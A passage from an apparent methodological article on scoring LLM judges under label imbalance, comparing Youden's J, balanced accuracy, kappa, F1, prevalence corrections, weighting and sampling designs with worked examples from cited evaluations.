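| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Discriminating | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

An annotator that ignores the items has an expected J of zero, however often it uses each label. If it flags 30% of the items at random, it catches 30% of the faulty ones and correctly passes 70% of the faithful ones. Its expected kappa is also zero, but unlike kappa, J doesn't fall as the rare label becomes rarer. The annotator with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.82, whose kappa fell from 0.64 to 0.07, has a J of 0.64 at every prevalence.

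Imbalance still makes J harder to measure. The discriminating annotator's sensitivity is estimated from only 11 faulty summaries, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.48 to 0.98. Missing one more faulty summary would lower balanced accuracy by 0.045, while wrongly flagging one more summary would lower it by less than 0.006.

### Three criteria for a measure

Collot and colleagues want a measure that meets three criteria:

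- It doesn't change when the mix of labels in the sample changes.
- It doesn't depend on which label researchers call "positive".
- It reflects how well the judge recognizes both classes.

Precision is the share of an annotator's flags that are correct, a / (a + c). It falls as the rare label becomes rarer, it becomes a different measure if we swap the labels, and it does not count the items the annotator missed.

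F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, simplifies to 2a / (2a + b + c). This is the same formula as rare-label agreement, so F1 depends on prevalence in the same way. It also ignores d, the number of items the annotator correctly passed. If "contains an error" is the positive label, F1 is 0 for the constant annotator and 0.55 for the discriminating one. If "faithful" is the positive label, the constant annotator scores higher, at 0.94 versus 0.91.

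Macro-F1 is the average of those two F1 scores, so swapping the labels doesn't change it, but it does depend on prevalence. For the annotator whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.82, macro-F1 is 0.82 in a balanced sample, 0.68 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.49 at 1%. Swapping the labels doesn't change accuracy either, but accuracy fails the other two criteria.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, reaches a similar conclusion about balanced accuracy, which Opitz calls macro recall. Macro recall has all five formal properties that the paper considers, including independence from prevalence, which macro-F1 lacks. Opitz also warns that researchers use the name "macro-F1" for two formulas whose results can differ by as much as 0.5. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall.

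Collot and colleagues also reject kappa and correlation because they care about correctness rather than consistency. They consider chance correction irrelevant when the true labels are known.

These criteria don't suit every purpose. An editor deciding whether to reread every flagged summary needs to know the precision, which depends on how common faulty summaries are. The stronger argument for J comes from using a judge to compare models.

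### Why a difference between models shrinks by J

Suppose a company wants to know which of two chatbots breaks its safety rules more often. Let x be the true share of a chatbot's answers that break the rules, and y the share that the judge flags. The judge flags violations at its true-positive rate (TPR), another name for sensitivity, and safe answers at its false-positive rate (FPR), which is one minus specificity. Therefore:

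y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x) = FPR + J · x

If the judge has the same error rates for both chatbots, the FPR cancels when we subtract one measured share from the other:

y₁ − y₂ = J · (x₁ − x₂)

A judge with a TPR of 0.82 and an FPR of 0.18 has a J of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. If two chatbots break the rules in 10% and 20% of their answers, this judge flags 24.4% and 30.8% of those answers, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 6.4. A judge with a J of zero would flag both chatbots equally often, and one with a negative J would tend to rank them in the wrong order.

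### Correcting a measured prevalence

We can also solve the formula for the true prevalence:

x = (y − FPR) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If the discriminating annotator flagged 30% of a new batch of summaries, the estimated share of faulty ones would be (0.30 − 0.146) / 0.672, or 23%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the formula can't be used if J is zero, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says it assumes a judge that does better than guessing. The formula can also give a negative prevalence if the judge, by chance, flags a smaller share of items than its FPR.

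Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for LLM judges and give a formula for its variance. In the notation used here, with n items that only the judge labels, and m₁ rare-label and m₀ common-label items that people label too, it is:

variance of x ≈ [y(1 − y)/n + x² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − x)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / J²

When x is small, uncertainty about FPR matters much more than uncertainty about TPR. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's labels for 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers, each labelled as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. If it called 5% of some set of pairs similar, the corrected share would be about 2%. But three mistakes in the 94 dissimilar pairs are consistent with an FPR anywhere from about 1% to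 9%, so the true share could easily be zero. The study's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty.

Researchers could instead use the same human labels to estimate the prevalence directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise, assuming that the judge can label an unlimited number of items. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.85 on both when the two labels are equally common. By our calculation from their formula, the minimum rises to 0.94 at a prevalence of 8.3% and 0.98 at 2%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

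### More than two classes

With several classes, balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of each class that the judge labels correctly:

balanced accuracy = (share correct in class 1 + … + share correct in class k) / k

With k classes, random guessing gives an expected balanced accuracy of 1/k. Collot and colleagues also describe a version of Youden's J that compares each class with all the others and averages the results. They call it a linear function of balanced accuracy, but that is true in general only if the other classes count equally in each comparison. If researchers pool the other classes, the average depends on how common each of those classes is.

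Weighting classes equally can give a few items a lot of influence. The Brazilian search dataset has 360, 66 and 11 pairs in its three relevance grades, so one mistake in the smallest grade would lower balanced accuracy by 3 points, while one in the largest would lower it by less than 0.1 points. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that classes with few or unreliable labels can make the measure volatile.

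The correction also works for several classes, but it needs a table showing how often the judge gives each label to items of each true class. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items with six possible grades and used 200 other items to estimate this table. The judge gave middle grades too often, labeling an average of 312 items "weak accept" when the true number was 250. The correction reduced this average to 265 but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8.

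### Two judges at a prevalence of 8.3%

Collot and colleagues illustrate their argument with two examples from real evaluations. In the first, two judges checked 1,000 items for safety violations, and 83 of the items were true violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| Safe items wrongly flagged | 133 | 69 |
| Safe items correctly passed | 784 | 848 |
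| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, and we calculate that its kappa is higher too (0.42, compared with 0.38). Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues conclude from the formula that A is the better judge, because it would preserve 61% of a true difference and B only 49%. They don't report whether A ranked any models more accurately.

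However, a larger measured difference isn't necessarily easier to detect. The share of answers that a judge flags varies randomly from sample to sample, with a standard error of √(y(1 − y)/n) for n answers. If two models have similar prevalences, the ability to tell them apart therefore depends on this ratio:

J / √(y(1 − y))

Collot and colleagues don't make this comparison. We calculated the ratio from their counts, assuming that each judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same at other prevalences:

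| True prevalence | Share flagged by A | Share flagged by B | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 9% | 1.69 | 1.76 |
| 8.3% | 20% | 12% | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| 30% | 33% | 22% | 1.31 | 1.18 |

The judges are almost tied at the prevalence in the example. At a prevalence of 2%, B is slightly better and would need about 8% fewer answers from each model to detect the same difference. At 30%, A is clearly better and would need about 18% fewer.

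J doesn't depend on prevalence because it is calculated from the judge's error rates within each class. But the number of flags does depend on how many items are in each class. At a prevalence of 2%, about 90% of A's flags are on safe answers. These false alarms add random variation without helping to distinguish the models. A's false-positive rate is almost twice B's, which matters most when nearly all the answers are safe.

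This ratio is closely related to the phi correlation. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show that:

phi = J · √(x(1 − x)) / √(y(1 − y))

Judges tested on the same items share the same x, so phi ranks them as the ratio does. Phi is 0.43 for A and 0.42 for B. Chicco and colleagues prefer phi, which they call MCC, to J because a high phi also requires most of a classifier's flags to be correct. With a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95, J is 0.94 at any prevalence, but at 1% prevalence only one flag in six is correct and phi is 0.40.

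They also concede that phi can mislead if the prevalence in the test sample is arbitrary. The relevant prevalence for comparing models is the one expected in the models' answers. Researchers who know a judge's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the ratio for that prevalence, whatever the mix of labels in the test sample.

### A ten-item difference

In the second example, 200 of 1,000 items were positive. Judge A caught 50 of them and wrongly flagged 20 others. Judge B caught 40 and wrongly flagged none. J is 0.225 for A and 0.20 for B, so Collot and colleagues again consider A better, although B's accuracy is slightly higher (0.84 versus 0.83).

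This is very weak evidence that A has the higher J. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the difference of 0.025 would be only about 0.6 standard errors. Even if A caught every item that B caught, which would make the comparison as precise as possible, the difference would be about 1.5 standard errors.

If we take the counts at face value, B would also distinguish models better than A. At a prevalence of 20%, the ratio is 0.88 for A and 1.02 for B, so B would need about 25% fewer answers. B catches fewer positives but never produces a false positive. The example therefore supports the case against choosing by J alone more than the case for it.

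### The simulation of 100,000 scenarios

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between judges. In each scenario, three judges assessed five models whose true prevalences were drawn at random from 1% to 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most of the ten pairs of models in the right order. The researchers then tested the judges on a separate labelled sample and checked how often the top scorer on each measure was also the best judge.

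| Measure used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge |
|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% |
| Accuracy | 67.5% |
| F1 | 61.7% |

Choosing at random would succeed about a third of the time. When researchers chose by balanced accuracy, the chosen judge ordered 3.3 percentage points fewer pairs correctly than the best judge did, on average. The gap was 6.7 points when they chose by accuracy. It more than doubled for accuracy when positive items were very rare in the labelled sample, but increased only slightly for balanced accuracy. (The paper gives two sets of sample sizes. The main text has 200 answers per model and 800 labelled items, while the appendix has 2,000 of each.)

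The simulated judges were unlike those researchers normally choose between, because their TPR and FPR were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Half were therefore worse than guessing and would tend to rank the models backwards. About seven in eight scenarios included at least one such judge.

Much of the task was therefore to avoid judges with a negative J. Balanced accuracy is well suited to that, but accuracy can fail badly at it. At a prevalence of 10%, a judge with a TPR of 0.05 and an FPR of 0.10 is worse than guessing, yet its accuracy is 0.82. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 would rank models far better, but its accuracy is only 0.72.

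Real judges may differ from each other much less than simulated ones. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 LLMs checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written for high-school classes. They recognized more than 96% of the correct feedback but less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Their accuracy was still high because most of the feedback was correct. Balanced accuracy would reveal the problem, since it can't exceed 0.625 at these error rates. But the simulation doesn't show how much balanced accuracy would help in choosing between 14 judges that all make the same kind of mistake.

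Sampling noise was also relatively unimportant in the simulation, because the five models' prevalences were spread between 1% and 50%, with neighbouring models differing by about eight points on average. Comparing two chatbots that break the rules in 1% and 2% of their answers is much harder, and a judge's false alarms matter more. A fairer test would use judges with realistic error rates and models with similar, low prevalences.

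### When a judge's error rates differ between models

The main result assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, for instance if an LLM judge favours answers from related models. The false-positive rates then no longer cancel:

y₁ − y₂ = J₁x₁ − J₂x₂ + (FPR₁ − FPR₂)

If the judge's FPR is 14% for one chatbot and 16% for another and its J is the same for both, their measured rates will differ by two points even when the chatbots are equally safe. Labelling more answers wouldn't remove this error. A higher J would make the measured differences between chatbots that truly differ larger relative to the error, which is a good reason to value J even when a judge with a lower J has less sampling noise.

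Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case when Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, judged whether two smaller models had answered biology questions correctly. The judge's J was 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's uncorrected labels put it 11.5 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models widened this false gap to about 22 points, with a 95% interval from 12 to 34.

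Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference. A small difference doesn't make the comparison safe, because two models can have the same J but different false-positive rates. On mathematics questions, the same judge's J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other. The shared correction put Gemma 3 about six points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero, even though the models' true accuracies were almost identical.

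Another approach is to have people label a random sample of each model's answers. GLIDE's *Estimators*, part of the documentation for a statistical software library, describes one such method, called PPI++:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

The weight λ is close to zero if the judge's labels are uninformative, so a bad judge does little harm. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

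PPI++ also needs new human labels for every model, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse the same ones if the judge's error rates are stable. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction also remains unbiased when the prevalence of violations differs between the labelled sample and the answers being evaluated, whereas the original version of PPI, in which λ is 1, does not. Researchers who use the Rogan–Gladen correction can therefore include extra violations in the labelled sample, provided that these are as easy for the judge to recognize as the ones in the models' answers.

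## The case for reweighting or balancing the items

Balanced accuracy gives each class equal influence through its formula. Researchers can get the same effect with the measure or test they already use by giving rare-label items more weight, or by having people label a sample that contains more of them. Calderon and colleagues propose weights for the alt-test because an LLM that always gives the common label can pass the unweighted version.

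### How the weighted alt-test works

The alt-test leaves out one human at a time and compares how often the LLM and that human do at least as well as each other. Calderon and colleagues change the calculation as follows:

1. Take the majority vote of the remaining humans as the item's label. The left-out human's own rating has no influence on it.
2. Give the item a weight equal to one over the share of items with that label. If 89 of 100 items have the label 5, each of them gets a weight of 100/89, or 1.12. If the other 11 have a lower label, each gets a weight of 100/11, or 9.09.
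3. Add up the weights of the items on which the LLM earns a point, and divide by the total weight. This is the LLM's weighted advantage probability. Do the same for the left-out human.
4. Subtract the LLM's figure from the human's to get the gap between them.
5. Calculate the test statistic, where ε is the allowance for the LLM's lower cost, s is the weighted standard deviation of the item-by-item differences in points, and n_eff is the effective sample size:

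t = (gap − ε) / (s / √n_eff)

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The LLM beats the human if t is far enough below zero. The winning rate and the correction for running several tests stay the same.

Weighting the items so that every label is equally common is a form of inverse probability weighting. Survey researchers normally use this method to make their results match the population, by giving extra weight to people the survey was unlikely to include. A random sample of summaries already has the natural mix of labels, and here the weights replace it with an artificial one.

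### The same weights turn accuracy into balanced accuracy

If n_c of the n items have a certain label, each gets a weight of n / n_c, so together they have a weight of n. This total is the same for every label. With k labels, weighted accuracy is therefore:

(n × share correct in class 1 + … + n × share correct in class k) / (k × n)

When each item is weighted by the total number of items divided by the number in its class, the total cancels and weighted accuracy equals balanced accuracy, the average of the shares labelled correctly in each class. The discriminating annotator labelled 76 of 89 faithful summaries and 9 of 11 faulty ones correctly, so both measures are (76 × 100/89 + 9 × 100/11) / 200, or 0.84.

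In the same way, the weighted advantage probability is the average of the advantage probabilities within each class. Weighting the alt-test and choosing judges by balanced accuracy are therefore closely related remedies.

### The constant annotator before and after weighting

Suppose we leave out one human, and the remaining humans give 89 of 100 summaries a 5 and the other 11 a lower rating. We treat all ratings below 5 as the same. The LLM always answers 5. The left-out human matches the others on 85 of the 89 fives and 8 of the 11 lower ratings.

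| Remaining humans | Left-out human | LLM | Items | Who gets a point | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | Both | 95.5 |
| 5 | Below 5 | 5 | 4 | LLM only | 4.5 |
| Below 5 | Below 5 | 5 | 8 | Human only | 72.7 |
| Below 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | Both | 27.3 |

Without weights, the LLM gets 92 points and the human gets 96, so the human leads by 0.04 per item. The standard error is about 0.035, and after subtracting the 0.2 allowance for experts from the human's lead, t is about −4.6. With that allowance, the LLM clearly beats this human, and it would pass the test if the other humans were similar.

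With weights, the LLM's advantage probability is (95.5 + 4.5 + 27.3) / 200, or 0.64, and the human's is 0.98. The human now leads by about 0.34, more than the allowance, so the LLM fails.

We can also compute both gaps from accuracy, because when there are only two labels and the remaining humans agree on every item, the gap is the human's accuracy minus the LLM's. Without weights, this is 0.93 − 0.89. With weights, it is the difference in balanced accuracy, 0.84 − 0.50. The weighted test therefore checks whether the LLM's balanced accuracy is within ε of the human's.

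An allowance of 0.2 is generous for balanced accuracy, which falls by only half as much as sensitivity when specificity stays the same. An LLM with the same specificity as the human could therefore catch almost 40 percentage points fewer of the faulty summaries and still pass, given enough items. A constant annotator could also pass if the human's Youden's J was below 0.4. Calderon and colleagues don't suggest a different allowance for the weighted test. Researchers who use the weights should probably choose a smaller allowance, based on how many missed rare items they could accept.

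### When the remaining humans disagree

The weights depend on a majority vote, but that vote can be tied. With three human annotators, only two remain after the test leaves one out, and those two may disagree. In another appendix, Calderon and colleagues break ties at random. If researchers did the same here, a summary could get a weight of 1.12 in one run and 9.09 in the next.

When there are only two labels, items on which the two remaining humans disagree also weaken the test. Either label matches exactly one of them, so the LLM and the left-out human both get a point. If the random choice puts such an item in the rare class, this tie gets a heavy weight and narrows the gap between their scores. In a large sample with an allowance of 0.2, an annotator that always gives the same label could pass if the remaining humans agreed on fewer than 40% of the items in the rare class, however careful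 the left-out human was. Researchers could avoid this by setting the weights only from items with a clear majority, or by using more annotators.

### Eleven items carry half the weight

Weighting can't add information about the rare class. In the example, the 11 lower-rated summaries carry half the total weight, so the result depends heavily on them. The effective sample size measures this loss:

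n_eff = 200² / (89 × (100/89)² + 11 × (100/11)²) = 39

The weighted result is therefore about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted items. For two labels and n items, with a share p in the rare class, the formula for this equivalent number of items simplifies to 4 × n × p × (1 − p). With 100 items, it gives 100 for a balanced sample, 30 at a prevalence of 8.3% and only 8 at 2%.

The loss is greater if we keep all five ratings. With the shares from the SummEval consistency ratings, 100 summaries would include two 1s, seven 2s, two 3s, no 4s and 89 5s. Each 1 and each 3 gets a weight of 50, compared with 14.3 for a 2 and 1.12 for a 5. The effective sample size falls to about 14, and the four summaries rated 1 or 3 carry half the total weight. If the LLM lost a point on one of them, its weighted advantage probability would fall by 0.125.

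A rating gets no weight if no summary received it, but a full share as soon as one summary does. With these shares and no 4s, the effective sample size for all 1,600 SummEval summaries would be about 222. If four of the 5s became 4s, those four summaries would carry a fifth of the total weight, and the effective sample size would fall to about 78. Researchers can avoid this by merging grades, as we did in the example, but they should merge them before seeing the results because merging can change which LLMs pass.

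Calderon and colleagues recommend replacing the t-test with a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, when there are fewer than 30 items. They don't explain whether this means the actual or the effective number of items. A sample of 100 summaries with five ratings is above the limit in actual items, but its effective number is well below 30.

### The effective sample size can be too optimistic

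The formula for the effective sample size uses only the weights. It gives the right precision if the differences in points have the same average and variance in both classes, which is often untrue. In the example, the test's formula gives a standard error of 0.083 for the weighted gap, while calculating the uncertainty within each class and combining the two gives about 0.068. The test is slightly too cautious here, but the LLM fails either way.

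The test's formula can also understate the standard error. Suppose an LLM and a human both label all 89 fives correctly. Of the 11 other summaries, the human alone is right on three, the LLM alone is right on three, and they tie on the remaining five. The gap between them is therefore zero. The test's formula gives a standard error of 0.083, and the LLM passes comfortably with an allowance of 0.2. The class-by-class calculation gives 0.11, and the LLM narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold.

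The class-by-class calculation is more trustworthy here, because all the uncertainty comes from 11 summaries and not 39. With 200 summaries in the same proportions, the LLM would pass by either calculation. Calculating the standard error separately for each class is easy, and we recommend it over the effective sample size whenever one class is this small.

### The weighted test lacks evidence from real data

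The appendix that proposes the weights gives formulas but no results. Calderon and colleagues suggest the method partly because of Mistral's success on SummEval, but their reported results for each aspect of SummEval don't use weights. They released their code and datasets, so other researchers could apply the weights.

Mistral's correlation with the experts on Consistency is only 0.10. If it were the same with two labels, Mistral's Youden's J would be about 0.05 and its balanced accuracy about 0.53, barely above the constant annotator's 0.50. An expert like the left-out human in the example would score about 0.31 higher, so Mistral would fail. This is a rough estimate, because the published correlation uses all five grades and we don't know each expert's balanced accuracy.

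The paper's simulations don't fill this gap, because they test the ordinary version and rarely produce severe imbalance. With four labels, Calderon and colleagues draw the label shares at random, with every possible combination equally likely. We calculate that one label's share would exceed 89% in only about one in 190 simulated datasets. Each setting used 50 datasets, so most settings would include none as imbalanced as the consistency ratings.

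The later AltRA-Test by Omar and colleagues relies on chance correction instead of label weights.

### Discarding, duplicating and collecting items

Researchers can also balance the sample itself. Collot and colleagues agree that a balanced set would be ideal for testing judges, and note that balanced accuracy then equals ordinary accuracy. But they object to both usual ways of balancing a set after people have labelled it, because discarding common-label items wastes expensive labels and adding rare-label items artificially shifts the distribution.

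The first objection holds for the 100 summaries. To balance them by discarding, we would keep all 11 faulty ones and a random 11 of the 89 faithful ones, leaving 22 equally weighted items. If we instead keep all 100 and weight them, the effective sample size is 39. Both methods estimate the same balanced accuracy, but discarding is less precise, and its only advantage is a simpler calculation.

Duplicating has a different problem. If we included each faulty summary eight times, we would have 88 faulty items and 89 faithful ones. The balanced accuracy would be almost the same as with weights, but a standard significance test would treat all 177 items as independent, even though there would still be only 11 different faulty summaries. The confidence interval would therefore be far too narrow.

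Collecting new rare items adds information, but they have to resemble those the LLM will be used on. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to look for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as an answer that the agent can read in a file. Clear flaws were scarce in the records they first collected, so they made more by altering the tests. They used these artificial flaws only to develop their LLM prompts and left them out of all the performance figures.

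Ideally, researchers would choose equal numbers of rare and common items before anyone labels them. At a prevalence of 11%, a balanced sample of 100 would be as useful as about 255 randomly chosen items. But researchers don't know which items are rare until people have labelled them. Mohl and colleagues estimate that they would need about 100 confirmed flaws to measure sensitivity usefully, and that finding them at a prevalence of 10% would mean reading about 1,000 records.

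### Choosing items by the LLM's own label

One shortcut is to have the LLM label every item first, then have people check equal numbers of flagged and unflagged items. Mohl and colleagues did this, aiming for 25 of each from every benchmark.

Without a correction, this makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Suppose the discriminating annotator labels 10,000 summaries, of which 1,100 are faulty:

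| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Contains an error** | 900 | 200 |
| **Faithful** | 1,300 | 7,600 |
| **Total** | 2,200 | 7,800 |

People then check 50 flagged summaries and 50 unflagged ones. On average, about 20.5 of the flagged summaries and 1.3 of the unflagged ones are faulty. The raw sensitivity is therefore 20.5 / 21.8, or 0.94, compared with a true value of 0.82. The raw specificity is 0.62, compared with a true value of 0.85. The sample included 50 of 2,200 flagged summaries but only 50 of 7,800 unflagged ones, so faulty summaries that the annotator missed were less likely to be sampled than those it caught.

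The shares within each column are still correct. About 41% of the flags are right in both the sample and the full set. Sensitivity and specificity are distorted because they compare items across columns. (Choosing items by their true label has the opposite effect, leaving sensitivity and specificity correct but distorting the share of flags that are right.)

Inverse probability weighting removes the bias by restoring the natural mix of flagged and unflagged items, which is its usual purpose. Each flagged item gets a weight of 2,200/50, or 44, and each unflagged item gets 7,800/50, or 156. The weighted counts match the full table on average.

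Mohl and colleagues applied this correction and also published the raw counts, so we can see how much it mattered. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| Type of flaw | Confirmed flaws in the sample | Raw sensitivity | Weighted sensitivity (95% interval) | Raw specificity | Weighted specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can access the answer | 62 | 0.84 | 0.70 (0.58–0.84) | 0.70 | 0.84 |
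| Unclear answer format | 20 | 0.70 | 0.25 (0.13–0.51) | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Agent can guess the answer | 19 | 0.95 | 0.93 (0.80–1.00) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Broken tools | 10 | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.42–1.00) | 0.71 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.4's raw sensitivities are all too high and its raw specificities all too low, and the same is true for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the other LLM tested. Reweighting makes the largest difference for unclear answer formats. GPT-5.4 caught 14 of the 20 confirmed flaws in the sample, but each of the six it missed represented about seven times as many records as each one it caught.

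The two errors sometimes cancel out in Youden's J, which is 0.54 with or without weights for access to the answer. But for unclear formats, weighting lowers J from 0.53 to 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.41 to 0.34 for Sonnet 4.6, which reverses their ranking. With only 20 confirmed flaws, the sample is too small to show which LLM is better.

The people who graded these records could see the LLMs' output. If this made them more likely to agree with a flag or overlook a flaw the LLM had missed, the weights wouldn't correct for it. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for evidence of pregnancy and fetal harm, used a safer procedure that by default hid the model's answer until the reader had committed to a label.

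### More rare items don't always mean a better estimate of sensitivity

In the example with 10,000 summaries, checking 50 flagged and 50 unflagged items finds about 22 faulty summaries, twice as many as a random sample of 100 would. The extra faulty summaries don't make the sensitivity estimate more precise. By our calculation, its standard error is about 0.13, compared with 0.12 for the random sample.

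The uncertainty comes mainly from the missed summaries, because the sample is expected to contain only one or two of them. There is a 27% chance that it contains none, and then the estimated sensitivity is 1. With one miss the estimate is about 0.85, and with two about 0.74. Checking more flagged items gives a much better estimate of how many flags are correct, but it doesn't find more missed summaries, which are all in the unflagged group.

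A graded score can guide sampling better than a yes/no flag, because misses are likely to be concentrated among the items the LLM was least sure about. *Counting the Uncounted* therefore sampled reports by the model's probability. It drew most heavily from those between 0.30 and 0.95, took 100 from above that range and 25 from below it, and then weighted each group to match its share of the population.

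The weak point of such a design is the group that the model confidently rejects. If people check 25 items from it and find no misses, the true share of misses could still be as high as 11%. When that group contains most of the items, that could mean many missed cases. Researchers should therefore not treat an error rate of zero as certain. *Counting the Uncounted* found no false positives among the true negatives that people checked, but still allowed for some in its later calculations.

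The weighted estimate is unbiased even if the LLM's probabilities are inaccurate, because the weights depend only on how likely each item was to enter the sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested this with LLMs that answered exam-style questions and stated how confident they were. Their confidence was poorly calibrated, but sampling by it still gave estimates of overall accuracy with little bias. Poor confidence scores do make the sampling less efficient.

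All of this requires known sampling probabilities, so a team that adds violations from an old archive or from users' complaints can't calculate the right weights. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains why this matters even if the team calculates sensitivity and specificity separately. If the LLM makes more mistakes on some kinds of content, such as high-risk posts that many people see, its error rates on a convenient set of examples can differ from its error rates in use. A Rogan–Gladen correction based on that set would then be wrong. The paper recommends drawing the labelled items with the same sampling probabilities as the main study and weighting them the same way.

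### Randomising the order of two answers

Pairwise comparisons are much easier to balance, because researchers choose which answer comes first. If they put the better answer first in a random half of the pairs, "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better" become equally common without anyone labeling more items. The balance that Collot and colleagues expect from pairwise comparisons therefore depends on varying the order of the answers.

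RewardBench shows what happens if they don't. Each of its pairs has one preferred answer and one rejected answer, and Norman and colleagues explain that the standard way of loading the data puts the preferred answer first every time. The correct label is then always "first", so kappa is zero for any judge that makes a mistake, just as it is for a constant annotator. (Norman and colleagues write that chance agreement "collapses" here, but it actually rises to equal raw agreement.)

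Before testing the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that no judge's kappa on RewardBench would exceed 0.05. They then randomised the answer order separately for each of the 2,981 pairs, as the benchmark's official script already does, and the 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. The prediction was wrong because the near-zero kappas came from the order of the answers, not from the judges or the pairs.

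Accuracy would have hidden the problem, because with the preferred answer always first, a judge that picked the first answer without reading either would be 100% accurate. Randomizing the order would lower its expected accuracy to 50%. Some real judges are sensitive to order. When Norman and colleagues showed judges the same MT-Bench pairs in both orders, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 19% of them.

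Weighting couldn't have repaired the fixed-order results, because no pair had "second" as its correct label and there was nothing to give more weight to. Researchers have to run the judge again with a different order. They can use a random order, which takes no more judge calls than a fixed one, or show every pair in both orders, which takes twice as many calls but balances the labels exactly and shows which verdicts depend on the order. If they use both orders, they should count the two verdicts on a pair as one item when they calculate confidence intervals.

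Neither method balances ties. If experts call only 5% of comparisons a tie, swapping the answers doesn't change that share, and a judge that never reports a tie can still match the experts on up to 95% of comparisons.

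## What the choice between these measures depends on

The measures disagree about which annotator did better on the 100 summaries, 11 of which contain an error:

| Measure | Constant annotator | Discriminating annotator | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.85 | Constant |
| PABAK | 0.78 | 0.70 | Constant |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.79 | Constant |
| Phi | undefined | 0.51 | – |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.47 | Discriminating |
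| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.84 | Discriminating |

Which ranking is right depends on what the labels are for, whether the human labels are correct, and how many rare items the sample contains. Further calculation can't determine it, because all of these scores come from the same counts.

### Which mix of labels should the score describe?

Accuracy describes an annotator's work on the sample's own mix of labels. Balanced accuracy describes its work on an imaginary sample in which half the items carry the rare label. The relevant mix depends on the job:

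| Job | What matters | Constant | Discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a whole corpus with few errors | Wrong labels per 100 items | 11 | 15 |
| Find the faulty summaries | Share of faulty summaries caught | 0% | 82% |
| | Share of flags that are right | no flags | 41% |
| Compare models by how often they make errors | Share of a true difference that the labels preserve (Youden's J) | 0% | 67% |

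Accuracy is the right measure for labelling a corpus if all mistakes are equally serious and the sample has the same mix of labels as the corpus. The editor needs sensitivity and precision. A team comparing models needs a high J, though sampling noise also matters. Kappa doesn't directly measure what matters in any of these cases, but it comes closest in the editor's. When the rare label is very rare, kappa is almost equal to rare-label agreement, which is low if most flags are wrong.

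Researchers can avoid relying on a measure's built-in weights by stating what each kind of mistake costs:

cost per item = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false flag

Annotators can be compared by adding up their errors, weighted by how harmful each kind is, at the label prevalence expected in use. If misses and false flags are equally harmful, this total ranks annotators the same way as accuracy. The discriminating annotator makes nine fewer misses than the constant one but 13 more false flags, so it does better if a miss is more than 13/9, or about 1.44, times as harmful as a false flag. If a miss is five times as harmful, the weighted total is 55 for the constant annotator and 23 for the discriminating one.

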